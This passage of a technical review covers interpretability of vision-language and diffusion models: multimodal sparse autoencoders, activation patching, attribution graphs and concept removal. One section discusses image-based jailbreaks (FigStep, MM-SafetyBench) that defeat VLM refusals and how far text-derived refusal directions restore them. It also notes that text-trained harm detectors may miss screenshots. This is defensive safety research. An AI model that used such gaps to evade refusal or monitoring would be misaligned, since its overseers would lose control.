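| One SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| One SAE, Iso-Energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
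| One SAE, group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, unpaired | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs, paired | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Pairing does well at retrieval, but correlation can also pair things that merely occur together, such as a pictured bat and the word "stadium", and those pairs would help retrieval too. A steering test is more convincing. For each of 80 kinds of object, Lee and colleagues found the text feature most associated with it, then added the paired image feature to the vectors of pictures without the object. With pairing, the edited vectors retrieved pictures containing the object more reliably than with either penalty.

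An overseer could use such a pair almost as easily as a single feature, but pairing features requires enough pictures and captions that contain the concept. Lee and colleagues also suggest that CLIP's training aligns frequent concepts better than rare ones. This would be unhelpful for safety, where many important concepts are rare.

### Whether a penalty can create agreement

A penalty that rewards shared features can make an SAE learn them even where the model has none. Lee and colleagues prove this for a single concept with two distinct directions. Under a version of the Iso-Energy penalty, the SAE merges the directions once the penalty's weight exceeds 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the cosine between them. In the giraffe example, ρ is 0.36, so the threshold is 0.94. Above it, the SAE learns the direction halfway between the two, despite the error of 0.32.

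Dhimoïla and colleagues saw a cruder failure in practice, where some features became active on every input when β was above 0.001. Such a feature is always active for both a picture and its caption, but it carries almost no information about either.

At lower strengths, the penalty worked better on artificial data, where the researchers knew the true features. When the image and text directions differed, the penalised and standard SAEs recovered the true activation patterns about equally well (0.81 and 0.83 out of 1), so the penalty had not created false shared features. When the directions were identical, the penalised SAE scored 0.52 and the standard one only 0.29, so a standard SAE can split a shared concept into separate image and text features. On real models, though, Dhimoïla and colleagues choose the largest penalty strength, β, that lowers explained variation by less than 0.05. This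 selects for the most sharing that still allows good reconstruction, which may be more than the model has.

Shuffling the captions would be a useful control. A researcher would give each picture a random caption, retrain the SAE with the same penalty, and count the features that still looked shared, since the penalty itself would have produced them.

To test whether the model itself splits a concept, it is better not to use SAEs. For giraffes, a researcher would subtract the average vector of pictures without a giraffe from the average vector of pictures with one, then do the same for captions. This cancels any constant difference between images and text. If the two directions agree as well as directions computed from two halves of the picture set, the model has one giraffe direction and the SAE caused the split. If they agree less well, the model has at least partly separate directions for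 images and text. The researcher can then use the caption direction to detect or steer giraffes in pictures, which is what matters to an overseer.

### Shared features inside a vision-language model

These results all concern the final vectors of paired encoders, but researchers have also looked for shared features inside the language model of a VLM.

*Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) examines 5,000 features of an SAE trained on layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. A larger VLM proposed one description of each feature from its top images and another from its top texts. The researchers called a feature multimodal if two models both scored the similarity of the two descriptions above 0.8. They counted 2,291 textual features, 470 visual features and 132 multimodal features.

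That makes under 5% of the labelled features multimodal, but the figure depends heavily on the method. The threshold comparison includes only 249 features, of which 223 count as multimodal at a threshold of 0.7 and 23 at 0.9. Lanza and colleagues also looked at only the top five images and top five texts for each feature, so a feature for dogs in general might not be counted as multimodal if its top images showed poodles and its top texts were about guide dogs.

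In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) tried to improve agreement between images and text without rewarding it directly. They trained their SAE, S²AE, on both image tokens and words from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but applied its extra penalties only to the image tokens. The method first groups image patches that are close together and attend to one another. One penalty encourages each feature to activate within a single group, and another encourages the patches in a group to use the same few features.

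At layer 15, the overlap between features and patch groups rose from 0.516 to 0.594. This is weak evidence of better concepts, because the penalties train the SAE to follow the same kind of groups. At layer 5, the share of features whose image and text descriptions agreed, as judged by a language model, rose by 4.3%. Liao and colleagues put no penalty on the words, so this rise is less likely to be a direct result of the training objective, but it is small.

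### Whether text-derived refusal directions work on images

Refusal is the most direct test so far of whether a safety direction transfers from text to images. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) describes how Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in text models by comparing average activations. Removing this direction disabled refusal, and adding it made the model refuse.

Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, used harmful requests that VLMs refused as plain text but often answered when an image designed to defeat their safeguards came with them. They computed a direction from text alone, using the difference between prompts the model refused and prompts it complied with, and used it to push activations back towards refusal. They compared this with several alternatives in five VLMs,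 at three layers each:

| Intervention | Average change in refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Text-derived refusal direction | +0.171 |
| Average shift caused by adding a harmless image | +0.219 |
| Extra shift caused by an attack image | +0.259 |
| Instruction to ignore the image | +0.267 |
| Random direction of the same size | −0.010 |

The text-derived direction clearly works better than chance. It restored about four-fifths as much refusal as the harmless-image shift and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary image questions. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.35 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.65, so they overlap only partly. But the image shift mostly reflects the presence of an image and isn't a refusal direction computed from images, so the comparison doesn't measure how much worse a text-derived direction works than an image-derived one for the same concept.

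The text-derived direction transferred only partially, so many attacks still worked. On MM-SafetyBench, it raised refusal from 4.6% to 18.5%. On FigStep, which writes the harmful request in the image and so most resembles a screenshot, it raised refusal from 40.9% to 56.1%, while the attack-specific direction raised it to 72.5%. The plain instruction did better on average than any direction, but an agent that has to read a screen can't ignore the image.

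The size of these gains depends on what counts as a refusal. Yin and colleagues looked for typical refusal words at the start of the answer. In a separate run, the harmless-image shift raised refusal by 0.41 on this measure but only 0.08 when a language model judged the answers, because the judge also counted soft refusals that the models were already giving without the shift. The gain from the text-derived direction would probably also be smaller under the judge.

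Other work suggests that images affect refusal less than text does. *Steering to Say No* (2026) found that vision contributed little to the refusals its steering method produced, and added a training term based on the image alone to compensate. *Compositional Unalignment* cites one study in which images and text shared safety neurons unevenly, and another in which the refusal vector shrank sharply in the middle layers when image and text conflicted. A direction derived from the multimodal model's own behaviour does not have to be transferred from text to images. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), such a direction increased refusal in all 21 comparisons, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points, but the refusals concerned questions that the picture could not answer rather than harmful requests.

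A monitor would need a direction for harm, which may differ from the one for refusal. *Compositional Unalignment* cites evidence that models encode the two separately. A harm detector trained on text could therefore fail on screenshots, even in a model where the refusal direction transfers.

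## Tracing circuits in vision-language models

Lenses and probes show what an image token contains. To find out which parts of a VLM turn that content into an answer, researchers have to change those parts and see how the answer changes. Activation patching does this for one set of activations at a time, while an attribution graph is meant to map the whole computation for one input.

### Choosing a contrast

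Patching needs two inputs that differ only in the property under study. In text, this is easy, as the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts showed. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, choose swaps with equal numbers of tokens, so every other word keeps its position. They measure how much of the original answer a patch restores:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

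LD is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". If LD is 4 in the Eiffel Tower run, −4 in the Colosseum run and 0 after patching, the effect is 0.5.

Photographs don't allow such a neat swap. Replacing a puppy with a goat also changes the outline, the shadow and the visible grass, and attention carries those changes to other image tokens, so many researchers add random noise instead. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) describes an early tool for the VLM BLIP that adds noise to all 577 patch embeddings. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough noise to every image token to reduce accuracy to chance.

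Adding noise works on any picture, but it produces activations unlike those the model normally computes. This is also a problem with text. When Zhang and Nanda studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the peak effect in the MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped names. On another task, the two methods identified different attention heads as important. The problem is worse with images because swaps, the better alternative, are harder to construct.

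In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) paired dataset images whose labels differ in one element, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. Patching with these pairs identified the middle MLP layers as important, whereas patching with noise identified only the last ones. Pairs made by repainting part of a photograph with an image generator gave similar results. Golovanevsky and colleagues consider the middle-layer result correct partly because studies of text models had found those layers important, but this reasoning assumes that VLMs work the same way.

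A stronger reason to prefer matched images is that noise can change the route by which the model reaches its answer. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, asked Qwen3-VL-4B the same question about two images with different answers. They copied the activations at the question's words from one run into the other, at every layer, and left the image tokens alone. The words then carried information about one image and the image tokens about the other, so the answer revealed which the model relied on. In a second experiment, they replaced the competing image with noise:

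| Task on photographs | Answer follows the words, with a matched image | Accuracy from the words, with a noise image |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 3.3% | 81.9% |
| Relative position of two objects | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Position in the picture | 89.9% | 95.8% |

The matched images show that when the model names an object, the final token normally gets information directly from the image tokens. The noise experiment alone would have suggested that this information goes through the question's words. The model can use that route, but for this task it does so mainly when the direct one is unavailable. Blocking the final token's attention to the image confirmed this, since accuracy on naming objects didn't fall. Text models also have backup circuits, although Salazar and colleagues say these compensate only partly.

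Listing the possible answers in the prompt also shifted object naming towards the route through the words. A circuit found with multiple-choice questions may therefore not be the one the model uses to write a caption.

Researchers also choose the direction of patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests which are necessary to maintain it. When a model has two routes to the same behaviour, each may be sufficient and neither necessary.

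A mirror image is a good contrast for a left-or-right question, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments. For a question about colour, one can recolour the object, as *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) does. That study patches every token position in a layer because the visual information is distributed across hundreds of tokens. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses the same recoloured image in both runs and changes the prompt, so that the model should answer from the picture in one run and from prior knowledge in the other. This contrast is clean, but it shows where the instruction takes effect rather than where the model represents the colour. Matched runs can also cover whole robot episodes or the click coordinates of an agent that reads screens.

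Another problem with patching single image tokens is that the important ones may not lie on the object. In *Where To Look?*, S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) restored one token at a time in noisy images and compared each token's effect with its patch's overlap with the object's bounding box. The correlation was 0.062 over 100 samples in CLIP, and it was also low in six VLMs. This fits evidence that encoders copy information between patches, but the measure exaggerates the mismatch because it divides the overlap by the combined area of the patch and the box. A patch wholly inside a box twenty times its size therefore scores only 0.05. The paper's main example of an influential token with little overlap scores 0.049, so its patch could lie entirely on the object. The share of the patch inside the box would be a better measure.

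### Comparing the circuits for text and images

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) asked whether a VLM uses the same parts for the text and image versions of a task. They tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on five tasks: counting objects, arithmetic, naming the colour of an object in a given position, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. In the counting task, the model received either a list such as "book tree book cup" or a picture of the same objects.

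Patching every attention head and MLP neuron separately would take too long, so they estimated each effect from gradients:

effect ≈ |(a′ − a) × average of ∂LD/∂a|

Here a is a component's activation on the prompt, a′ is its activation on another prompt with a different answer, and the average covers five points between the two inputs. They ranked the components by this estimate and kept the smallest set that preserved more than 80% of the model's performance when activations from the other prompt replaced those of all other components. The text circuits contained 7% of the components on average, and the image circuits 15%.

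To measure overlap, they divided the number of shared components by the number in either circuit, then rescaled the result so that 0 means no more than chance and 100% means identical. The average was 18%. They also swapped parts of the circuits, for example using the text circuit's components for the question in the image task:

| Tokens | Overlap | Effect of swapping the components |
|---|---|---|
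| The image, or the text that replaces it | About 0% | Performance falls to the level of random components |
| The question | 12% | Little change |
| The final token | 38% | Little change |

The model seems to use different components for text and images to do the same work at the question and the final token. It also processes the image itself in a functionally different way from text. A developer who uses text prompts to find a harmful circuit and then disables it could therefore leave another circuit that produces the same behaviour from images.

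The percentages probably understate the true overlap. Gradient estimates are noisy, so even circuits from two halves of the same set of prompts would not match perfectly, and their overlap would be a fairer ceiling than 100%. Most of the image tasks also compare two entirely different pictures, which may add irrelevant components to their circuits, while the arithmetic images differ only in the digits on a white background. Arithmetic had the smallest image circuits in all three models (3%, 7% and 5% of components), which fits this explanation, although arithmetic may also need fewer components.

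Nikankin and colleagues then used their findings to improve the models. Image tokens become more like the matching text as they pass through the layers, but much of this happens after later tokens have already drawn information from them. They therefore ran the model once, stored the image activations from a later layer, and ran it again with those activations inserted at an earlier layer. For counting in Qwen2-VL, moving activations from around layer 20 to around layer 15 worked best.

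This "back-patching" raised accuracy on the image tasks by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, the gains were 3.2 to 4.6 points. Part of the gain could come from giving the image tokens more layers of processing, so the researchers also back-patched the text prompts, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. They reported the best of the many pairs of layers they tried, so some of the improvement may be due to selection. Repeating the procedure on the same input usually lowered accuracy, perhaps because each round moved the activations further from those the model normally produces.

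The gains show that changes to image tokens between layers can matter. Ghosh and colleagues had found that captions kept nearly the same meaning when image tokens came from an earlier layer, but a caption can keep its meaning even when the model has lost the detail it needs to count seven objects.

### Finding the layers that process the image

In *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models* (October 2026), Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues tested how much of this processing a VLM can do without. They replaced the outputs of the attention and MLP projections at every image token with their average over 100 examples, but kept whatever earlier layers had written to the residual stream. They did this for more and more layers, working up from the first layer and then down from the last, and measured how far accuracy fell.

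In Qwen2.5-VL-3B and two LLaVA models, replacing the projections for image tokens in many early or late layers often had little effect on accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply once the replacement reached the middle layers (roughly 14 to 21 in the Qwen model). Replacing the projections for text tokens reduced accuracy at every depth. Later tokens get image information through some of the replaced projections, so the result suggests that most of the necessary transfer happens in the middle layers.

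This experiment shows which computations the model can do without, which may differ from those it normally uses. Salazar and colleagues' results show that if the final token can't read the image in late layers, the model may get the same information from the question's words. A layer's apparent importance also depends on the choice of replacement. Averages did less damage than zeros, noise or a random token's activation, so any of those would have made more layers look essential.

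Chowdhury and colleagues used the results to skip computation, cutting it by 55% across four models while keeping about 94% of the original accuracy. In a looser setting, they chose early and late layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that could each be skipped while losing at most 5% of the accuracy on 100 validation examples, then skipped both groups at once. Accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, fell from 77.3% to 18.2%. The two groups may have been redundant, so that the model could do without either one but not both. Anyone who uses patching to identify irrelevant parts of a model should therefore test removing them all together.

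### Building an attribution graph

Patching locates important components but does not show what they represent. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to identify both the components and what they represent by adapting attribution graphs to Gemma-3-4B, which has a SigLIP vision encoder and a 34-layer language model. The encoder divides an 896 × 896 pixel image into 4,096 patches and pools them into 256 image tokens.

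They first trained a transcoder for each MLP layer, on a mixture of plain text, captioned ImageNet photographs and questions about images:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc))

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input, z holds the feature activations, and TC(x) is the estimate of the MLP's output. TopK keeps the 48 largest activations. The graph includes the remaining error, MLP(x) − TC(x), as a separate node. Training took about 60 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

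Next, they ran the model on an image and a prompt and held its attention patterns, normalisation factors and other nonlinearities at the values from that run. This makes the influence of one feature on another linear. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

A = a_s × (d_s · J e_t)

where a_s is the source's activation, d_s is the direction it writes to the residual stream, e_t is the direction the target reads, and J describes how the frozen network carries one to the other. If a "planet" feature has an activation of 4 and the bracketed weight is 0.5, it contributes 2 to a "Mars" feature. The contributions to a target sum to its value before the ReLU.

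In a text transformer, these contributions can pass only from earlier tokens to later ones. Gemma 3 lets all image tokens attend to each other, so Yang and colleagues had to allow contributions in both directions between them.

The image also makes the graph much larger. With 48 active features per token in each of 34 layers, the 256 image tokens have 256 × 48 × 34 = 417,792 active features, while a 20-token text prompt has 32,640. Yang and colleagues kept at most 7,500 feature nodes, which would be 23% of the text prompt's features but is under 2% of the image's. Pruning usually reduced a graph to fewer than 2,000 features.

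To interpret a feature, the researchers looked at the images and text that activated it most. For image tokens, they also made heat maps by multiplying attention matrices from the encoder's last layers, to estimate which regions each token drew on. Sometimes they added a small set of relevant pictures, such as 30 photographs of sea otters for a sea otter graph. Finally, they grouped by hand the features that seemed to have the same function and added up the contributions between groups to produce the circuit, a diagram of a few labelled boxes.

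Computing a graph for a simple question took 20 minutes on one H100 GPU. Collecting the examples needed to interpret about 1,000 features took another 20 GPU-hours, plus human work. This might be practical for investigating one serious incident, but not for monitoring an agent that processes thousands of screenshots.

### What the graphs showed

Features that responded to both how a thing looks and the words for it emerged from about layer 20. Earlier features were mostly specific to images or text. This broadly agrees with Venhoff and colleagues, who found that image tokens in Gemma-2-2B began to fit text features around layer 18 of 26. But the addition example includes a numeral feature in the lower layers, so images and text may share simple concepts in earlier layers.

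Given a picture of "1 + 2 =", the model activated features for the numeral 3 in its intermediate layers. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model does part of the sum using visual features. They also found features for mathematical operations in the middle and upper layers, which may do the arithmetic in a form shared with text. The graph can't show which features compute the sum because, as they acknowledge, it is hard to distinguish a feature that helps to compute an answer from one that represents the answer.

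The model also made a well-known mistake, reporting five fingers on a hand with six. In the graph, a visual feature for hands activated features for the number five, leading to the answer "5". The graph had no feature for six objects, and the model scored "6" no higher than unrelated digits. This supports the explanation that the model answered from what hands usually look like, although the feature could also be missing because the transcoder never learned it or because pruning removed it. It is less clear whether the encoder failed to register the sixth finger or the language model ignored it. A probe trained to count fingers from the 256 image tokens would help to distinguish these cases, since Veikherman and colleagues found that VLMs often have evidence they do not use.

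Yang and colleagues tested some circuits by intervention. They gave the model a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet", suppressed the middle-layer features for the appearance of Mars, and activated features from the graph for a picture of Earth. The later features and the answer changed to Earth. This shows that the edited features can control the output, and gives some evidence that they are linked to the later features. The result would be more convincing if activating random features equally strongly did not have this effect.

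Yang and colleagues made these interventions on a substitute model, in which transcoders replace the MLPs, and judged the results by eye. A feature that controls the substitute might not have the same effect in Gemma. Making the same edits in Gemma would test this, and repeating them on a hundred pairs of pictures would give a success rate. Neither step would require new training.

The other limits would be harder to remove. All the results come from one model, and its two-way attention may have made tracing harder. People built the circuits by hand, so another team might group the features differently. The heat maps sometimes failed to pick out a relevant region, which leaves some visual features without a clear label. Because the method freezes attention, the graph doesn't show why a word attended to one patch rather than another. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) lists frozen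 attention as a limitation for text models too, but it matters especially here because attention carries information from the image to the words.

Yang and colleagues also saw many near-duplicate visual features in their graphs. One proposed remedy is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature found at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers:

m̂_l′ = Σ W_l→l′ z_l + b_l′, summed over layers l up to l′

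With a cross-layer transcoder, a concept that persists through ten layers could need one feature instead of ten. Draye and colleagues trained one on the text model Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. But cross-layer transcoders don't remove the duplicates that arise when, for example, twenty neighbouring patches all show fur. For those, *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) averages each feature's activation over the patches. This shrinks the graph but discards where in the image the feature was active.

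### Using transcoders to check grounding

In May 2026, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, trained both transcoders and SAEs on every layer of Gemma-3-4B and compared them. Both reconstructed the MLP outputs well, leaving about 5% of the variation unexplained. For a word in a caption, they scored each image patch by adding up the contributions of its features:

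S = Σ fᵢ (dᵢ · g)

where fᵢ is a feature's activation, dᵢ is its direction, and g is the gradient of the word's score with respect to the MLP output. They then removed the ten highest-scoring patches. In their examples, the transcoder's patches matched the word better, and removing them lowered its probability more.

They conclude that transcoders capture the model's computation more faithfully than SAEs, but the formula gives reason to doubt this. Adding up fᵢdᵢ over all the features gives the reconstructed MLP output, apart from a constant offset. Since both methods reconstruct nearly the same output, a plain sum should give nearly the same patch scores. Any difference would have to come from the offsets and reconstruction errors, not from the features. The right baseline would be to multiply the MLP's actual output by g, which requires neither a transcoder nor an SAE.

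Another test paired photographs with questions that don't depend on them, such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the ten highest-scoring patches barely changed the answer. Damianos and colleagues take this as evidence that transcoders do not assign false importance to images, but removing any ten patches should have little effect when the answer doesn't depend on the picture. Their traced circuits are better evidence because they show almost no connection between the image and the answer.

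The study also tried to detect hallucinations from the shape of the graph. It used 150 of the model's answers, 100 of which GPT-5 had labelled as hallucinated, and described each graph with five numbers, such as the average distance between the tokens it connected. A simple classifier reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning that it ranked a hallucinated answer above a correct one 68% of the time. Random guessing scored 0.55 on this small sample, rather than the expected 0.5. Average token distance influenced the classifier most, and it might partly reflect the length of the answer. The study did not compare the classifier with a linear probe or with the probability the model gave its own answer, both of which would need far less computation than a graph.

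## Following features through the denoising steps of an image generator

An attribution graph explains one forward pass. To make a single image, a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 may run the same network 50 times, each time on the partly cleaned image from the previous run. A feature can therefore appear at the third step, persist for twenty more and then fade. The same applies to video generators and to robot policies that produce movements by denoising.

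With no output vocabulary for the logit lens, the nearest substitute is to remove all the estimated noise at once and look at the picture:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜε) / αₜ

Here xₜ is the noisy image at step t, ε is the network's estimate of the noise, and αₜ and σₜ are the known amounts of image and noise in the mixture. Late in the process x̂₀ resembles the finished image, but early on it is a blur.

Steering has a complication of its own. Many generators run the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerate the difference:

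ε = ε_empty + w(ε_prompt − ε_empty)

Suppose an edit shifts a run's estimate by δ. Making it in both runs shifts the result by δ, while making it only in the prompted run shifts the result by wδ. Adding the feature in the prompted run and subtracting it in the other shifts the result by (2w − 1)δ, or 14δ when w is 7.5. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) add and subtract features this way in SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, because they found that identical edits in the two runs inhibit each other.

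### Training on a one-step model

The easiest way to deal with many steps is to train the SAE on a model that needs only one. Surkov and colleagues used SDXL Turbo, a distilled version of SDXL that can produce an image in one to four steps. They ran it for one step on 1.5 million captions. At each position in a 16 × 16 grid, they recorded what each of four attention blocks added to the residual stream, which gave 384 million vectors per block.

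Without retraining, the SAEs still explained much of the variation when Turbo ran for four steps and when the original SDXL ran for twenty. To test the features, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of images from the same noise with prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny", and moved features from one run into the other. Across nine kinds of edit, SAE features allowed finer control than single neurons or whole activations. One block was most effective for adding, deleting and changing objects, and another for changing colour, background and style.

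Dictionaries trained on one-step transformers also work on multi-step models. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on SANA-Sprint, a one-step model, and reused them on its multi-step teacher. To choose one feature for a request such as "red dress", the method compares the text with the image patches that activate each feature most. It then adds the chosen feature's direction inside the outline of the dress.

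With the best dictionary, a single feature achieved 86% of the gain from a simpler method, on both the one-step model and its teacher. The simpler method uses the difference between the activations for the original prompt and for a prompt describing the desired result, but it requires generating the desired picture first. The single-feature scores are also somewhat flattering, because Xu and colleagues picked the best strength for each picture and included no random direction in their main comparison.

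Subtracting the text vector for "dress" from the one for "red dress" before the search gave better edits with every dictionary, but on the multi-step teacher it also changed more of the picture outside the dress.

*D-Scope* also shows why reconstruction is easy to overrate. One of its 150 SAEs explained 99.97% of the variation while using only 1.5% of its features. This can happen when a few directions account for nearly all the variation, and it leaves very few features to search for a concept such as a red dress.

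### When layout and style become fixed

A one-step dictionary is cheap, but its training data contain no history. To study timing, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step process in Stable Diffusion v1.4. (*CASL* (2026) also records activations at one fixed step.)

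They named the features automatically by running an object detector and a segmentation model on 40,000 finished images. They gave a feature an object's name if the area where the feature was active overlapped the object's outline with an IoU (intersection over union) above 0.5. IoU is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

For 5,000 new prompts, they predicted each object's outline from the active features. At the first step, when x̂₀ shows nothing recognisable, the predictions already had an average IoU of about 0.26. Accuracy rose until the middle of the process and then levelled off. The first-step IoU is hard to judge without a baseline, because the main subject is often near the centre of a picture and a fixed blob there would overlap many outlines. Predicting the outline from the features of a different image of the same object would show how much the accuracy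 depends on the particular image.

The interventions are more convincing. At early steps, Tinaz and colleagues could confine a bee, a book or a dog to a chosen quarter of the image. At middle steps, the same kind of edit caused distortions without changing the layout, and in one case it turned a teacup into a book. Adding a "cartoon" feature at early steps changed the composition without producing a cartoon, whereas adding it at middle steps produced the style and kept the layout. At the final steps, both kinds of edit changed only fine texture.

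If an edit fails at one denoising step, that is only weak evidence that the feature is unrelated to the concept, because the same edit may work at another step. For example, a researcher who added the "cartoon" feature only at the first step would wrongly conclude that it has nothing to do with cartoons.

### Sharing one dictionary across steps

Separate SAEs make it hard to say whether feature 1,722 at one step corresponds to any feature at the next. A shared dictionary avoids this, but it has to fit activations whose distribution changes as the noise disappears. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, tell the SAE which step it is reading by rescaling and shifting its input:

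x′ = x(1 + sₜ) + bₜ

On the diffusion transformer PixArt, this reduced the error on held-out data from 0.0123 to 0.0102 and raised the cosine similarity between original and reconstruction from 0.935 to 0.944. Training on a random sixteenth of each image's tokens raised the similarity more, to 0.962 without information about the step and 0.964 with it. At the reported sparsity of 5%, a dictionary of 73,728 entries would use about 3,700 per token. Good reconstruction is unsurprising with so many entries in use, and a person could hardly inspect them all.

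*SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) uses one dictionary of 10,240 features for four blocks and all 50 denoising steps of SDXL. Only 20 features are active at a time, and they explain about 60% of the variation. The shared dictionary shows that the features for a given concept change during denoising. In the earliest of the four blocks, the overlap between a concept's five leading features and its leading features at the start fell from 0.75 to 0.49. As the earliest block's features for a concept such as "train" or "horse" faded, features for the same concept became active in later blocks.

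### Modelling what changes between steps

A shared dictionary still encodes each step separately. An SAE could instead take in the whole sequence of activations at one position, so that each feature describes how activations change over time. But neighbouring steps are very similar. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, sampled six of the 50 steps and found that a linear prediction from one sampled step explained about 67% of the variation in the next.

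Suppose "grass" first appears at the second of four samples with a strength of 4, then retains 90% of its previous strength at each later sample, giving the sequence (0, 4, 3.6, 3.24). An SAE that misses the grass has a squared error of about 16 + 13 + 10.5 = 39.5. If it misses an equally strong feature that first appears at the last sample, the error is 16. Training on raw sequences therefore favours features that appear early and persist.

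Yeung and colleagues' method, ReSAE, replaces each activation after the first with the part that the previous one does not predict:

rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

The grass then becomes (0, 4, 0, 0). Missing it adds 16 to the squared error, the same as missing the late arrival. The researcher recovers the feature's path through the original activations by carrying its direction φ forward with the same linear maps, φᵢ = Wᵢφᵢ₋₁ + uᵢ, where uᵢ is the part of the direction that enters at sample i.

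Most of ReSAE's features act at a particular time. About 64% of them had at least three-fifths of their effect on one transition between samples, compared with 4% for an SAE on raw sequences. 21% of ReSAE's features acted mainly in the last two transitions, compared with 3% for the other SAE.

Yeung and colleagues then introduced a change at a known time. For 290 pairs of prompts, such as one for a cat and one for a tiger, they switched from one prompt to the other at one of four points. A linear classifier tried to recover the point from the change in the SAE's features, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. They also repeated the test with the five most informative features:

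| Design | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, five features | Variation in activations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE per step, on the unpredicted part | 63% | 42% | 44% |
| One dictionary shared across steps | 35% | 32% | 53% |
| One SAE on raw sequences | 31% | 33% | 58% |
| ReSAE | 45% | 40% | 47% |

When the classifier is given every feature, the design that reconstructs the activations best is the worst at locating the change. Separate SAEs locate it best, but each of their features belongs to one step, so the active features already identify the step. When the classifier is given only five features, separate SAEs perform about as well as ReSAE, which can also follow a feature across steps. On a diffusion transformer, ReSAE with five features located a change of class label in 62% of cases, compared with 54% for an SAE modelled on TIDE.

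ReSAE is therefore a good choice for finding when something entered an image. It is less informative about what happened next, because the fitted maps W carry every feature forward whether or not the network still uses it. Yeung and colleagues note that the five features did not identify the kind of edit, and that a feature's meaning and causal role are still unresolved. For steering, ReSAE worked about as well as the other designs.

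### Where the prompt's concepts are

Researchers use causal tracing to find where a concept is in the network, rather than when it appears during denoising. They corrupt the prompt and restore one part of the network at a time. Samyadeep Basu and colleagues applied this method to a diffusion model in 2023. Lin and colleagues draw on this line of work to contrast visual concepts with factual recall in text. Visual concepts are spread across the denoiser but can be localised in the text encoder.

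The text encoder is therefore a more compact target for editing a concept. Later studies found more specialisation inside the denoiser. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that particular attention blocks produce styles and objects, which agrees with the specialisation seen in SDXL Turbo. Newer transformers also separate text and image less clearly, because prompt tokens and image tokens attend to each other throughout the network. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) concludes that a prompt's meaning does not simply stay on the tokens that encode it.

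### Removing a concept

Concept removal is the main practical use of these SAEs so far. SAeUron, a 2025 method by Bartosz Cywiński and Kamil Deja, trains one SAE on a single block's activations from all the denoising steps, without giving the SAE the step number as input. Lei and Yao use SAeUron's method for choosing features. They write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, then score each feature by its share of the total activation on prompts with the concept minus its share on prompts without it, averaged over steps. A feature that accounts for 6% of the activation on prompts with a horse and 1% on prompts without one scores 0.05.

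They remove the ten best features in each block by subtracting their directions from the block's output. Leaving out the scaling for each block and step, the edit is:

h′ = h − λ Σ gⱼzⱼdⱼ

Here zⱼ is the feature's current activation, dⱼ is its direction, and gⱼ falls from 1 for the best feature to 0.1 for the tenth. A λ of 1 would cancel the best feature's contribution. Lei and Yao cap the size of the edit but set λ to 5 for nudity and 10 for other concepts, which pushes the model away from the concept instead of only deleting it.

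On 142 prompts that tend to produce nudity, a detector flagged 59 of SDXL's original images and one after the edit. The best of five rival methods left 16 flagged, according to figures from another paper. On a larger set of prompts, the edit reduced flagged images from 139 to one, which the detector flagged for a bare foot.

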